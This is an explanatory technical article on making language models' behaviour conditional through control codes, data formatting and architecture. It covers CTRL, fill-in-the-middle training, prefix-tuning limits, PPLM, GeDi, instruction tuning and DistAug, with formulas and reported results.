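# Control codes, data formatting and architecture as ways to make a language model's behaviour conditional

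## Three places where a condition can enter a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and generates new text by sampling from them. Developers usually want the same model to do different things, such as write a product review or a horror story, translate on request, or fill a gap in the middle of a document instead of continuing from its end. The model's behaviour is conditional when it depends on a signal that accompanies the text.

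Developers can make a model's behaviour conditional by labelling or rearranging its training text, so that a marker in the input later triggers the behaviour. They can also redesign the training procedure or the network architecture. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) argued that changing the text is generally the better choice. They studied infilling, which is generating a missing passage from the text before and after it, but they made the argument about additional skills in general.

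### From tokens to conditional probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from very small units and merges sequences that occur often, so a frequent word becomes one token and a rare word several. GPT-2, the model introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Developers can also add special tokens that don't represent ordinary text and serve only as markers.

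Let x be a text made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole text into a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given all earlier tokens, so a network that can predict the next token can assign a probability to any text. It can also generate text by sampling a token, appending it and predicting again. Such a model is called autoregressive.

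Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. With natural logarithms, a correct token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Nobody has to annotate the text, because it already contains the correct token at every position.

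A condition c changes the formula very little. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model on text that begins with a control code, a marker that announces what kind of text follows. They wrote the probability as

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The condition c now appears in every factor, including the one for the first token. If c is a token at the front of the text, ordinary next-token prediction already conditions on it, so the network and the loss can stay as they are.

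### Attention, masks and positions

Most current language models descend from the Transformer, a network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The layers use attention to exchange information between positions.

Attention works as follows. For every position the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one position with the keys of all positions, which gives one score per position, and divides the scores by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output for the position is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form, with d for the length of a key:

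Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so the causal mask blocks it. The mask sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

Attention without a mask does not depend on word order, because a weighted sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding to each embedding. This encoding is a vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Developers who want to build a condition into the network most often alter its embeddings, positions or masks.

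*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) removed the causal mask and changed the training task to match. In the new task, called masked language modelling, the model has to restore a randomly selected 15% of the tokens from the context on both sides. A special mask token replaces 80% of the selected tokens. Because the mask token never occurs in later use, random tokens replace another 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. Apart from the attention mask, the smaller BERT model has nearly the same architecture as OpenAI's first GPT model. Researchers often call the version with two-sided attention an encoder and the version with the causal mask a decoder.

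A masked language model uses context on both sides of a hidden token, but Xiao and Zhu (2025) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that it predicts each hidden token independently of the others, even when they depend on each other. Its predictions therefore do not follow the chain rule, which would condition each token on the ones before it, and this makes the model poor at generating long passages.

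BERT also illustrates the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text, which for BERT was books and Wikipedia articles with about 3.3 billion words. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Each fine-tuning result reported by Devlin and colleagues takes at most an hour to reproduce on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised processors. Developers can introduce a condition at either stage, and the choice affects both the expense and the result.

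### One sentence in four forms

The table below shows four training formats for a proverb that Xiao and Zhu use as an example. The words in brackets stand for special tokens.

| Format | Training example | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The early bird catches the worm | Each token, from the tokens before it |
| Control code in front | Proverbs The early bird catches the worm | Each token, from the code and the tokens before it |
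| Parts rearranged | (prefix) The early (suffix) the worm (middle) bird catches | Each token, from the tokens before it in the new order |
| Tokens masked | The (hidden) bird catches the (hidden) | Only "early" and "worm", from the visible tokens on both sides |

The bracketed words in the rearranged example are sentinel tokens, which mark where each part of the document begins. This is the format of fill-in-the-middle training, which Bavarian and colleagues studied. The model still has a causal mask, but "bird catches" comes last, so the model can use both "The early" and "the worm" to predict those words. In the masked example, the words stay in their original order, and the model can use the words to the right of the gap only because it has no causal mask.

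### Text, objective and network

A condition can enter a language model through the training text, the training objective (the quantity that training minimises) or the network. The data route is to label, rearrange or transform the text while leaving the network unchanged. The architectural route is to change the network's attention, embeddings or modules. Changing the objective doesn't fall wholly under either route.

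Radford and colleagues proposed a similar classification in 2019. They reasoned that a general system should model p(output | input, task), and they listed three ways to supply the task: in the architecture, for instance with separate modules for each task; in the training algorithm; or in language, as part of the sequence. With the third option, a translation example consists of the words "translate to french", the English text and the French text.

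Real systems often combine these options. BERT has to distinguish two sentences in one input, and Devlin and colleagues used two methods to do this. They put a separator token between the sentences, which changes the text, and added to every token an embedding that identifies its sentence, which changes the network.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *UL2*, wrote that training objective and network architecture are "commonly conflated" and set out to separate them. They described a family of training tasks by three numbers: the average length of the hidden spans, the share of the text to hide, and the number of spans. The task becomes ordinary language modelling when a single hidden span covers the entire text, and it resembles BERT's when there are many short spans. In their experiments, the choice of task had a significantly larger effect than the choice between a decoder and an encoder-decoder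 network. Although the tasks are part of the objective, they also gave each type of task its own sentinel token, a control code in the text that lets a user later switch the model between modes.

The more recent *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of encoders and decoders trained on the same data with the same recipe. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters outperformed a decoder with 1 billion, even after the decoder was trained further with masked language modelling. On generative tasks, decoders did better. What a model learns to predict in pretraining therefore matters a good deal, and changing the objective later does not easily undo its effect. However, the comparison cannot completely isolate the objective, because encoders and decoders also differ in their attention masks.

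Some properties that seem architectural, such as prediction order, can be set in the text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a scheme that reverses a portion of the training samples and puts a direction token in front of every sample. The token determines whether the model predicts from left to right or from right to left, while the causal mask and the loss remain standard.

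In *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) reached a conclusion close to that of Bavarian and colleagues, but they worked with models that can in principle restore any part of a text, including a gap in the user's prompt. These masked diffusion language models start from hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. Yet when they hid the opening of a prompt, the public version of one model, LLaDA, filled most of it with end-of-text tokens. Standard fine-tuning hides tokens only in the response, so the model had not practised restoring prompts at that stage.

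Fujinuma and Sakaguchi then hid tokens in both parts during fine-tuning and had the model grade other models' answers using a prompt it had partly filled in itself. On the BigGen-Bench test, the correlation between its grades and those of human annotators was 0.08 for the public model, 0.41 after fine-tuning with the usual masking, and 0.55 after fine-tuning with the new masking. Much of the gain came from fine-tuning on grading examples, but the new masking added substantially to it. The remedy changed the training objective, not the network or the training text, so it is stronger evidence against the need for a new architecture than for the data route.

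Users can also steer a finished model. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates methods that act during training from those that act during generation, such as careful prompting or a second model that adjusts the token probabilities at each step. Methods that act during generation can leave the model's parameters unchanged and fall outside the choice that Bavarian and colleagues described.

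### The 2022 argument and how to test it

In their discussion of related work, Bavarian and colleagues described two approaches to infilling. One uses new architectures such as SpanBERT and XLNet, which change the objective and the attention mechanism. The other uses data formatting, which they regarded as a form of control code, related to CTRL and DistAug. DistAug trains a model on transformed data and indicates to the model which transformation was applied. They granted that both approaches can produce infilling, but judged it generally "easier and more universal" to teach a model further skills through new training distributions than to hardwire them. A training distribution is the mixture of texts and formats on which a model trains, with their frequencies.

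The claim is more a considered opinion than a finding, because the paper's experiments compare models trained with and without rearranged documents, and do not compare the data route with SpanBERT or XLNet. Bavarian and colleagues also acknowledged that other objectives and architectures may be better for infilling. They cited work in which a BERT-style model did better than models like theirs, although mostly where the gap was a single token. Their division into two approaches also has no separate category for the objective. Testing the argument requires breaking it into smaller claims.

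A method is "more universal" if it can express more kinds of behaviour. Labels can mark anything that distinguishes one group of texts from another, and transformations can create examples that no one has written. Neither method removes the causal mask. Rearranging a document can put later text before a gap so that the model can use it to fill the gap, but each token still has access only to what precedes it in the new order.

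Adding a condition to a language model can affect the abilities it would otherwise have had. Bavarian and colleagues called the effect on existing capabilities, together with the trade-off in computing, "the most critical question" for any addition to a language model. They proposed deciding in advance how much of the original ability one is willing to lose, then gaining as much of the new ability as possible within that limit. This procedure applies equally well to a new format and a new network, so it is a fair way to compare them.

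How easy a method is to implement depends on how much redesign it requires in the data preparation, the training code, the network and the software that runs the finished model. Putting the condition in the data has an obvious advantage here, but not always a large one. Xiao and Zhu describe training with a freely chosen prediction order, the idea behind XLNet, as relatively easy to implement in a Transformer because it needs only suitable attention masks. A change to the text, even if trivial to program, may still require a new pretraining run.

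The 2022 argument leaves out how reliably a condition holds. A marker in the text influences the output only through learned attention weights, which are not guaranteed to be large when the rest of the input favours different behaviour. A causal mask, by contrast, sets certain attention weights to zero for every input. This guarantee is narrow, because the mask controls which information can reach a position but not what the model does with it. How much reliability a behaviour needs depends on its use. A style label that fails one time in a hundred is a small nuisance, but an attacker can exploit a marker that fails that often at separating a user's instructions from untrusted text.

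## CTRL: training on text that begins with a control code

In 2019 Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, the largest made public at that time. A prompt, the opening text that a model continues, gives only rough control over what follows, and they wanted users to have more explicit control.

CTRL was a standard Transformer with a causal mask and 48 layers. Its training text was the new part: 140 GB from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, Amazon reviews, news sites, 45 sections of Reddit and other sources. Each source had a domain code, such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Reviews". One version of the model trained on sequences of 256 tokens and another on sequences of 512. Every sequence began with its domain code, even if it started in the middle of a document. Other codes, such as a review's rating, appeared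 within the text, often at the start of a document.

The loss is the usual one with the code added to the context. For a training set D in which the k-th sequence xᵏ has the code cᵏ:

L(D) = − Σₖ Σᵢ log p(xᵢᵏ | x₁ᵏ, …, xᵢ₋₁ᵏ, cᵏ)

The labels added almost no work or computation. They came from information that already accompanied the text, such as the site it was on, so nobody had to annotate documents, and a domain code takes up only one of the 256 or 512 positions in a training sequence. But pretraining the new model took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU processors.

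### How one token affects the whole text

The causal mask hides only later tokens, so every position in a sequence can use a code at the front. To predict the next word after "Reviews A knife", for example, the network compares the query at "knife" with the keys of all three tokens. "Reviews" receives some of the weight, so the output at "knife" includes that share of the code's value vector. The output would be different if the code were "Horror".

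The second layer computes its queries, keys and values from these altered vectors. From this layer on, the code affects each word both directly and through earlier words whose vectors already contain some of the code's value. After the last layer, different codes therefore give different probabilities for the next word. In Keskar and colleagues' samples, "A knife" continues with "is a tool" under "Reviews" and with "handle pulled through the open hole" under "Horror". Each new word then joins the context and makes more text of the same kind likely.

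Because the code comes first, the mask lets it attend only to itself, so its vectors, including its key and value in each layer, do not depend on the text that follows. The network learns to use "Reviews" during training because the code makes words such as "bought" easier to predict, which lowers the loss.

### Prefixes in front of a frozen model

If a control code works by adding a key and a value to each layer, one might be able to add suitable keys and values to a finished model instead of pretraining it with codes. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) describes a method of this kind, which freezes the model's parameters and trains only a few vectors placed before the input in every layer.

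Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what such a prefix can change. Let Aᵢⱼ be the attention weight that position i gives to position j without a prefix, and tᵢ the resulting output. Now put a vector s in front, which receives the weight αᵢ. With W for the matrix that turns s into a value, the new weights and output are:

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = αᵢ W s + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

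Attention weights must sum to one, so adding a prefix reduces the weights of all other tokens by the same proportion. If two words had weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and the prefix takes half of the total, their weights fall to 0.3 and 0.15, and the first is still twice the second. Within that layer, the prefix can shrink the old output and add a vector with a fixed direction, but it cannot change how much attention one word gets relative to another. It can affect attention in later layers, though in a more restricted way than changing the model's weights can.

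Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small Transformers that processed lists of numbers. One model had learned to sort in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Its accuracy at sorting in descending order reached 85% when they retrained all its parameters for that task, but 0% when they trained only a prefix.

Another model had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two. Its training examples did not indicate which task applied, so it scored about 25% on each. Training a single-vector prefix for one of the tasks raised the score on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix also produced a combination of learned skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. A prefix failed at counting how often each number occurred, which needs a skill the model had not learned. A small weight update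 with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix reached 92% on counting in a similar model.

The same algebra applies to CTRL's codes, because "Reviews" is also a token in front of the text. Training with the code avoids the limit by changing the weights. The network learns the attention patterns that each kind of text requires, and the code only has to select among them, much as the prefix did in the four-task model.

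These experiments used toy problems, and Petrov and colleagues left open how far the limits apply to large models. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) proved that a prefix of freely chosen vectors can make even a single attention layer with random weights approximate a wide class of functions, if the prefix is long enough or its vectors are large enough. A control code is a single token from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be lengthened or replaced with arbitrary vectors in this way. For prompts made of ordinary tokens, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that a model which cannot solve a long task without a prompt will, with high probability, also fail with a prompt much shorter than the task.

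### From domains to invented web addresses

Most of CTRL's codes name a domain and set the overall style. "Horror" stands for a Reddit section of scary stories and "Legal" for one that gives legal advice. Users can add further codes to narrow the output. With no prompt beyond the codes, "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, while a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case.

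Web addresses gave finer control. Keskar and colleagues put each web document's address before its text during training, so they could later prompt the model with invented addresses. They wrote a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. The model generated a report about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. Given an address about a spotted "star", it wrote about astronomy for CNN's site and about the actress Winona Ryder for an entertainment site. The generated text could still be false. The 2007 address was dated September, after Gordon Brown had replaced Blair.

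Task codes work as templates. Given "Translation", an English sentence and the label "French:", the model continues with a French translation. The "Questions" code prompts short factual answers in the same way. Keskar and colleagues also tried combinations that were absent from the training data. When they put a French opening after "Politics", the model continued in French in the form of a Reddit post, although the training text for that code had no French examples of this kind. When they combined the "Diet" code with the translation template for English and German, the model produced pairs of translated sentences that formed a connected account of losing weight, although the translation data consisted of shuffled, unconnected sentences.

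### How well the codes hold

Keskar and colleagues supported their claim of control mostly with sample texts like these. The samples show that a code or a combination can work, but the paper doesn't report how often it does.

Later measurements were less favourable. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), a Salesforce study that shares three authors with CTRL, gave several models the openings of 50 book chapters and had people rate the continuations for positivity from 1 to 5. CTRL's continuations averaged 2.86 with the code for a five-star review and 2.90 with the code for a one-star review, so the rating had no useful effect on tone. The codes did affect genre. Raters thought that about 30% of CTRL's texts resembled Amazon reviews, compared with 8% for an unsteered GPT-2 model. CTRL had learned ratings only from product reviews, and its codes did not separate sentiment from genre.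 Krause and colleagues also tried "Books" followed by a rating, but this new combination failed, and the positive and negative versions were usually identical for several sentences.

A prompt can also outweigh a code. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found that, without a prompt, CTRL with its "Wikipedia" code produced markedly less toxic text than other models. It lost most of this advantage when the code was followed by the first half of a sentence from the web, about twelve tokens on average. Even when the prompt was harmless, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples was 44% with the Wikipedia code and 50% with the code for general web text.

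### Working backwards from text to source

A model that gives the probability of a text under each code can also rank the codes for a given text. Bayes' rule states that

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The chain rule gives p(x | c) when code c stands in front of the text. The prior p(c) is the weight given to each code before looking at the text. An empirical prior uses each domain's share of the training data, while a uniform prior treats all domains alike.

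The choice can reverse the ranking. In the following example, with invented numbers, the three domains make up 1%, 4% and 95% of the data.

| Domain | p(x given c) | p(c given x), uniform prior | Share of data | p(c given x), empirical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 60% | 1% | 5% |
| Science | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 30% | 4% | 11% |
| Wikipedia | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 10% | 95% | 84% |

With the uniform prior, the results are 6, 3 and 1 divided by their sum. The empirical prior first multiplies each number by the domain's share, which gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.95. Keskar and colleagues found that the empirical prior favoured large domains too heavily, and used the uniform one. The prior matters less for long texts, because small differences in token probability multiply. If one code makes every token 10% more probable than another code does, it makes a 50-token text more than 100 times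 as probable.

The results are sensitive to small details. The top three sources for "Global warming is a lie." were Reddit's sections for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. Without the full stop, a section that explains things in simple terms ranked first, and conspiracies dropped out of the top three. According to Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, the version with the full stop is a complete statement, while the other may be the beginning of a longer sentence.

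Keskar and colleagues warned against using attribution as a test of truth. Contradictory statements often had the same top sources, because competing claims appear in the same discussions. They called the method a descriptive tool for finding correlations in large amounts of text. Salesforce went further in its announcement, saying the method identifies the sources most likely to have influenced the model. The formula does not support that claim, because it compares how well different codes predict a text and does not trace which documents changed the model's parameters.

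### Steering a finished model instead

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, objected that CTRL's approach means fixing the codes in advance and training a very large model. Their alternative, PPLM, leaves the parameters of an existing model unchanged and steers it during generation. It combines two probabilities:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

An ordinary language model, GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, provides p(x), the probability of text x. A small attribute model estimates p(a | x), the probability that the text has the desired attribute a. The attribute model can be a list of words on a topic, which needs no training, or a classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute.

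Before generating each token, PPLM calculates which change to the keys and values GPT-2 has stored for the text so far would raise log p(a | x), and shifts them a small step in that direction. It repeats this three to ten times. A second term in the calculation keeps the new predictions close to the original ones, since the text would otherwise soon stop making sense. GPT-2 then predicts the next token from the shifted keys and values. The full method also generates several texts and keeps the one that the attribute model scores highest. Because PPLM alters the keys of the words themselves, the limit that Petrov and colleagues found for prefixes does not apply to it.

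Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with CTRL on five of their seven topics. CTRL had no matching code for the other two, military and space, which illustrates their objection. They generated one CTRL text for each of 20 openings per topic and 15 openings per sentiment. Annotators saw a CTRL text beside a PPLM text, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one, both or neither had the attribute. Three people judged each pair, and the majority judgement was used.

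| Measure | CTRL | PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| On topic (100 pairs) | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Fluency in the topic test, from 1 to 5 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| Correct sentiment (30 pairs) | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Fluency in the sentiment test, from 1 to 5 | 3.54 | 3.36 |

The gaps amount to six texts out of 100 for topic and two out of 30 for sentiment, too few to show that either method is better. The figures are also averages across codes with very different results: all of CTRL's texts were on topic with "Christianity", but only a quarter were with "Legal". The comparison also doesn't isolate the method of control, because CTRL had almost five times as many parameters as GPT-2, while PPLM could select from several attempts. In a separate test of PPLM's parts, that selection raised sentiment accuracy from 39.6% to 73.7%.

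PPLM avoids pretraining a new model but adds computation to every text it generates. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token with PPLM on a larger version of GPT-2, about 50 times as long as without it. Their own method, GeDi, steers with control codes and takes 0.095 seconds per token. It uses a small model trained with two opposite codes, such as positive and negative, to apply the formula for source attribution to every candidate for the next token. It then uses the results to adjust the probabilities of a larger model, whose parameters stay fixed.

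Whatever the two codes have in common cancels out in this calculation. The small model had been trained on film reviews, and when Krause and colleagues generated text from it directly, more than half of its continuations of book chapters resembled film reviews. When they used it to steer GPT-2, that share fell to between 2% and 7%. Average positivity was 3.65 with one code and 1.98 with the other, so the small model had learned the difference in tone.

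### From codes to instructions

Another drawback of fixed codes is that users have to know them, and new tasks don't have one. Krause and colleagues found that CTRL did poorly with topic codes that were not in its training data. Instructions in ordinary language replaced codes for many purposes because they can describe tasks that have no code.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, most of them instructions for its task, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. To test whether the model could follow new instructions, they trained it on all the datasets except those of one type, such as translation, and tested it on that type. The model, FLAN, did better than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples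 in the prompt.

One of their experiments compared instructions with something very close to a control code, the name of the task and dataset placed before each input. The version trained with names did substantially worse on unseen types of task, whether they tested it with names or with instructions. This is probably because a new instruction shares words and structure with instructions from training, while a new name may share very little with the old ones.

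FLAN still makes behaviour conditional through data. Developers also kept using control codes for information they have about a document but users rarely include in a request, such as its web address or quality. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on instructions improved performance on unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. CTRL had far fewer than 8 billion parameters.

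## DistAug: training on transformed data and naming the transformation

In DistAug, short for distribution augmentation, labels tell the model how developers transformed a training example, such as by rotating a picture or reversing a sentence, whereas CTRL's codes describe where a text came from. Jun, Child and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI introduced the method in *Distribution Augmentation for Generative Modeling* and tested it mostly on images. Three of them later worked on the fill-in-the-middle paper.

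Jun and colleagues wanted a better regulariser, a technique that keeps a large model from memorising a small training set. The ability to steer the model by requesting a particular transformation was a by-product, and it wasn't very useful for rotated photographs.

### How a generative model picks up distortions

When data is scarce, developers often use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of their examples. This works well for classifiers. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a quarter turn, so the original picture x and the transformed picture t(x) have the same correct label y. The classifier learns to ignore rotation, which is usually desirable.

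A generative model learns p(x), the distribution of its training pictures. If three quarters of them are rotated, about three quarters of the pictures it generates will be too. Developers of image generators therefore mostly used horizontal flipping, because a mirrored photograph usually looks like another photograph. Stronger alterations, such as cutting out part of the picture, produce images that rarely occur in the original data.

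The problem also affects generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces pictures and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. According to *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), a GAN trained on augmented pictures learns to generate augmented pictures. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by transforming both the generated and the real pictures before they reach the discriminator. Training then does not reward the generator for adding the distortions.

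This remedy can fail if every picture gets a random quarter turn before the comparison, because the discriminator can no longer detect whether the generator's pictures were upright. Rotations can then "leak" into the output, in the words of *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*. The remedy also requires a discriminator, which an autoregressive model doesn't have.

### Two objectives

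Let E stand for an average over the training examples x and over transformations t drawn at random. One of the possible transformations is the identity I, which leaves the example as it is. Ordinary augmentation minimises the first of these two losses, and DistAug the second:

L_data = E [ − log p(t(x)) ]

L_dist = E [ − log p(t(x) | t) ]

Suppose t is one of four equally likely rotations, and write p₀, p₉₀, p₁₈₀ and p₂₇₀ for the distributions of the pictures after each rotation. A model minimises the first loss by learning the mixture

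p(z) = ¼ p₀(z) + ¼ p₉₀(z) + ¼ p₁₈₀(z) + ¼ p₂₇₀(z)

which produces an upright picture a quarter of the time. A model minimises the second loss by learning each of the four distributions separately. Setting t to the identity then selects p₀, the distribution of the original pictures. In principle this works however drastic the other transformations are, provided the model has enough capacity to learn them all.

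Jun and colleagues also rewrote their loss to show why it regularises. Adding and subtracting log p(x | I) splits it into the ordinary loss on unaltered examples and a penalty:

L_dist = E [ − log p(x | I) ] + E [ log p(x | I) − log p(t(x) | t) ]

The second term grows when the model predicts the original pictures much better than the transformed ones. A model that memorises the upright version of a picture incurs this penalty unless it memorises all the other versions too.

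The condition enters the model much as CTRL's codes do. An autoregressive image model reads a picture as a sequence of numbers preceded by a start vector. Jun and colleagues replaced this vector with the sum of one embedding for each kind of transformation. They used four rotations, two options for transposition (swapping rows and columns), six orders of the colour channels, and 24 arrangements of the picture's quarters, so 36 embeddings can represent 1,152 combinations. In the released training code, *train.py*, index 0 stands for the unaltered option of each kind, and the program uses it for evaluation and sampling.

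### Gains on small pictures

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs with 50,000 for training. The model was a Sparse Transformer, which saves computation by letting each position attend to only some of the earlier ones. Jun and colleagues measured the loss in bits per dimension, which uses base-2 logarithms and averages over all the colour values in an image.

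The table gives results on the test images for models with 152 million parameters. Dropout, an older regulariser, switches off a random share of the network's internal values during training. RandAugment is a set of random distortions developed for classifiers.

| Training data | Dropout | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 60% | 2.88 |
| Horizontal flipping, without a condition | 40% | 2.79 |
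| DistAug: RandAugment | 25% | 2.66 |
| DistAug: rotation | 40% | 2.59 |
| DistAug: rotation, transposition | 40% | 2.56 |
| DistAug: rotation, transposition, colour | 10% | 2.58 |
| DistAug: rotation, transposition, colour, jigsaw | 5% | 2.53 |

The best earlier result on this benchmark was 2.80, from a model with 58 million parameters. Without DistAug, enlarging that model to 152 million parameters made it worse, but with DistAug the larger models kept improving. The strongest version also needed very little dropout. It predicted unaltered pictures best, even though only one in 1,152 of its training pictures is completely unaltered if the program draws every option uniformly, as Jun and colleagues describe.

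Regularisation cannot be the whole explanation, because DistAug also helped models too small to overfit much. Jun and colleagues trained models with 15 million parameters on one kind of change at a time and measured the loss on validation pictures:

| Change to the training data | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| None | 2.82 |
| Rotation | 2.69 |
| Transposition | 2.73 |
| RandAugment | 2.73 |
| Colour channels reordered | 2.75 |
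| Jigsaw | 2.78 |
| 75% of examples from ImageNet, another image collection | 2.80 |
| 75% of examples in fixed random pixel orders | 2.88 |

Rotation helped far more than the jigsaw, even though it multiplies the possible training pictures by only four and the jigsaw by 24, so the amount of extra data doesn't explain the ranking. A rotated photograph still has edges and surfaces that continue from one pixel to the next, whereas a random pixel order destroys this local structure, which may be why it hurt. Jun and colleagues could not say why some transformations work so much better than others, but they suggested that a rotation is a simple enough function for the network to learn once and reuse.

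DistAug made models with only 2 million parameters perform worse, because they had too little capacity to learn all the distributions and learned none of them well. DistAug also helps little when data is plentiful relative to the model. On 64×64 ImageNet images, adding rotation reduced the loss from 3.432 to 3.427 with 152 million parameters and from 3.425 to 3.419 with 303 million. The models without DistAug needed no dropout on this dataset, which suggests that they were not overfitting.

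### What the condition is worth

To isolate the effect of naming the transformation, Jun and colleagues trained two models, applying heavy RandAugment 99% of the time. They gave only one of the models a signal for whether a picture had been distorted.

| | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per dimension | 2.715 | 2.708 |
| FID (lower is better) | 42.0 | 21.1 |
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.36 | 7.52 |

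FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, uses features from an image classifier to compare the statistics of generated and real pictures. Conditioning on the transformation halved the FID but hardly changed the likelihood. The unconditional model had learned to imitate its training data, including the distortions, and rarely produced a clean picture.

Simple arithmetic shows why the likelihood changed so little. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose half of the training pictures are distorted and a model without a condition learns the mixture perfectly:

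p(x) = ½ p(x | original) + ½ p(x | distorted) ≥ ½ p(x | original)

In base-2 logarithms, the model loses at most one bit on any original picture compared with a model that knows the condition. Spread over the picture's 3,072 numbers, that is about 0.0003 bits per dimension. At 2.7 bits per dimension, the whole picture takes more than 8,000 bits, so one bit is negligible.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an extreme case of this, a hypothetical mixture of 1% of a good model and 99% of a bad one. Its samples are bad 99% of the time, but its log-likelihood per picture is at most log 100 (4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits) lower than the good model's. The proportions match those in the RandAugment experiment. For a CIFAR-10 picture, 6.64 bits is 0.0022 bits per dimension. The measured gap of 0.007 is about three times as large, so the unconditional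 model probably also learned the original pictures slightly less well, unless the difference is chance variation between training runs.

Fine-tuning did not repair the unconditional model, so in this case the condition had to be present from the start of training. Jun and colleagues trained the model for a further 10 to 100 passes over the original pictures, and neither the quality of its samples nor the share of undistorted ones changed much.

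The damage would be smaller, and a marker less important, if the model had part of a picture to continue. Theis and colleagues point out that their mixture could still work well for tasks such as filling in missing pixels, because the visible part shows which component fits. Suppose each visible number is twice as probable under the original distribution as under the distorted one. After ten numbers, the evidence favours the original by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, which outweighs the initial odds of 99 to 1 against it and raises its probability from 1% to about 91%.

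Naming the transformation does not guarantee good samples either. The model trained with all four kinds of rearrangement had the best likelihood, but its FID was 42.9, worse than the 27.8 for the model trained with ordinary flipping. The model trained with only rotation and transposition had an FID of 21.8. Jun and colleagues thought that the largest set might have had too many transformations for the model to condition on. Sampling from the rotation and transposition model at a temperature of 0.94, which slightly favours the more probable values, reduced its FID to 12.7, comparable to good GANs of the time.

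Later image models used the same idea. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) describes a network that receives nine numbers specifying the geometric transformation of each training picture. All zeros means the picture is unaltered, so setting them to zero during generation gives ordinary pictures. Even with this signal, colour distortions were consistently harmful.

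### Reversed text

Jun and colleagues also tried DistAug on language. For one model, they independently reversed the order of sentences, the order of words, and the letters within words. "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "mat the on sat cat the" with the words reversed, and "eht tac tas no eht tam" with the letters reversed. Predicting the word-reversed version from left to right amounts to predicting the original sentence from right to left.

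| Task | Without DistAug | With DistAug |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8, text from Wikipedia (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.968 ± 0.001 |
| English to German translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 26.23 ± 0.77 | 26.82 ± 0.24 |

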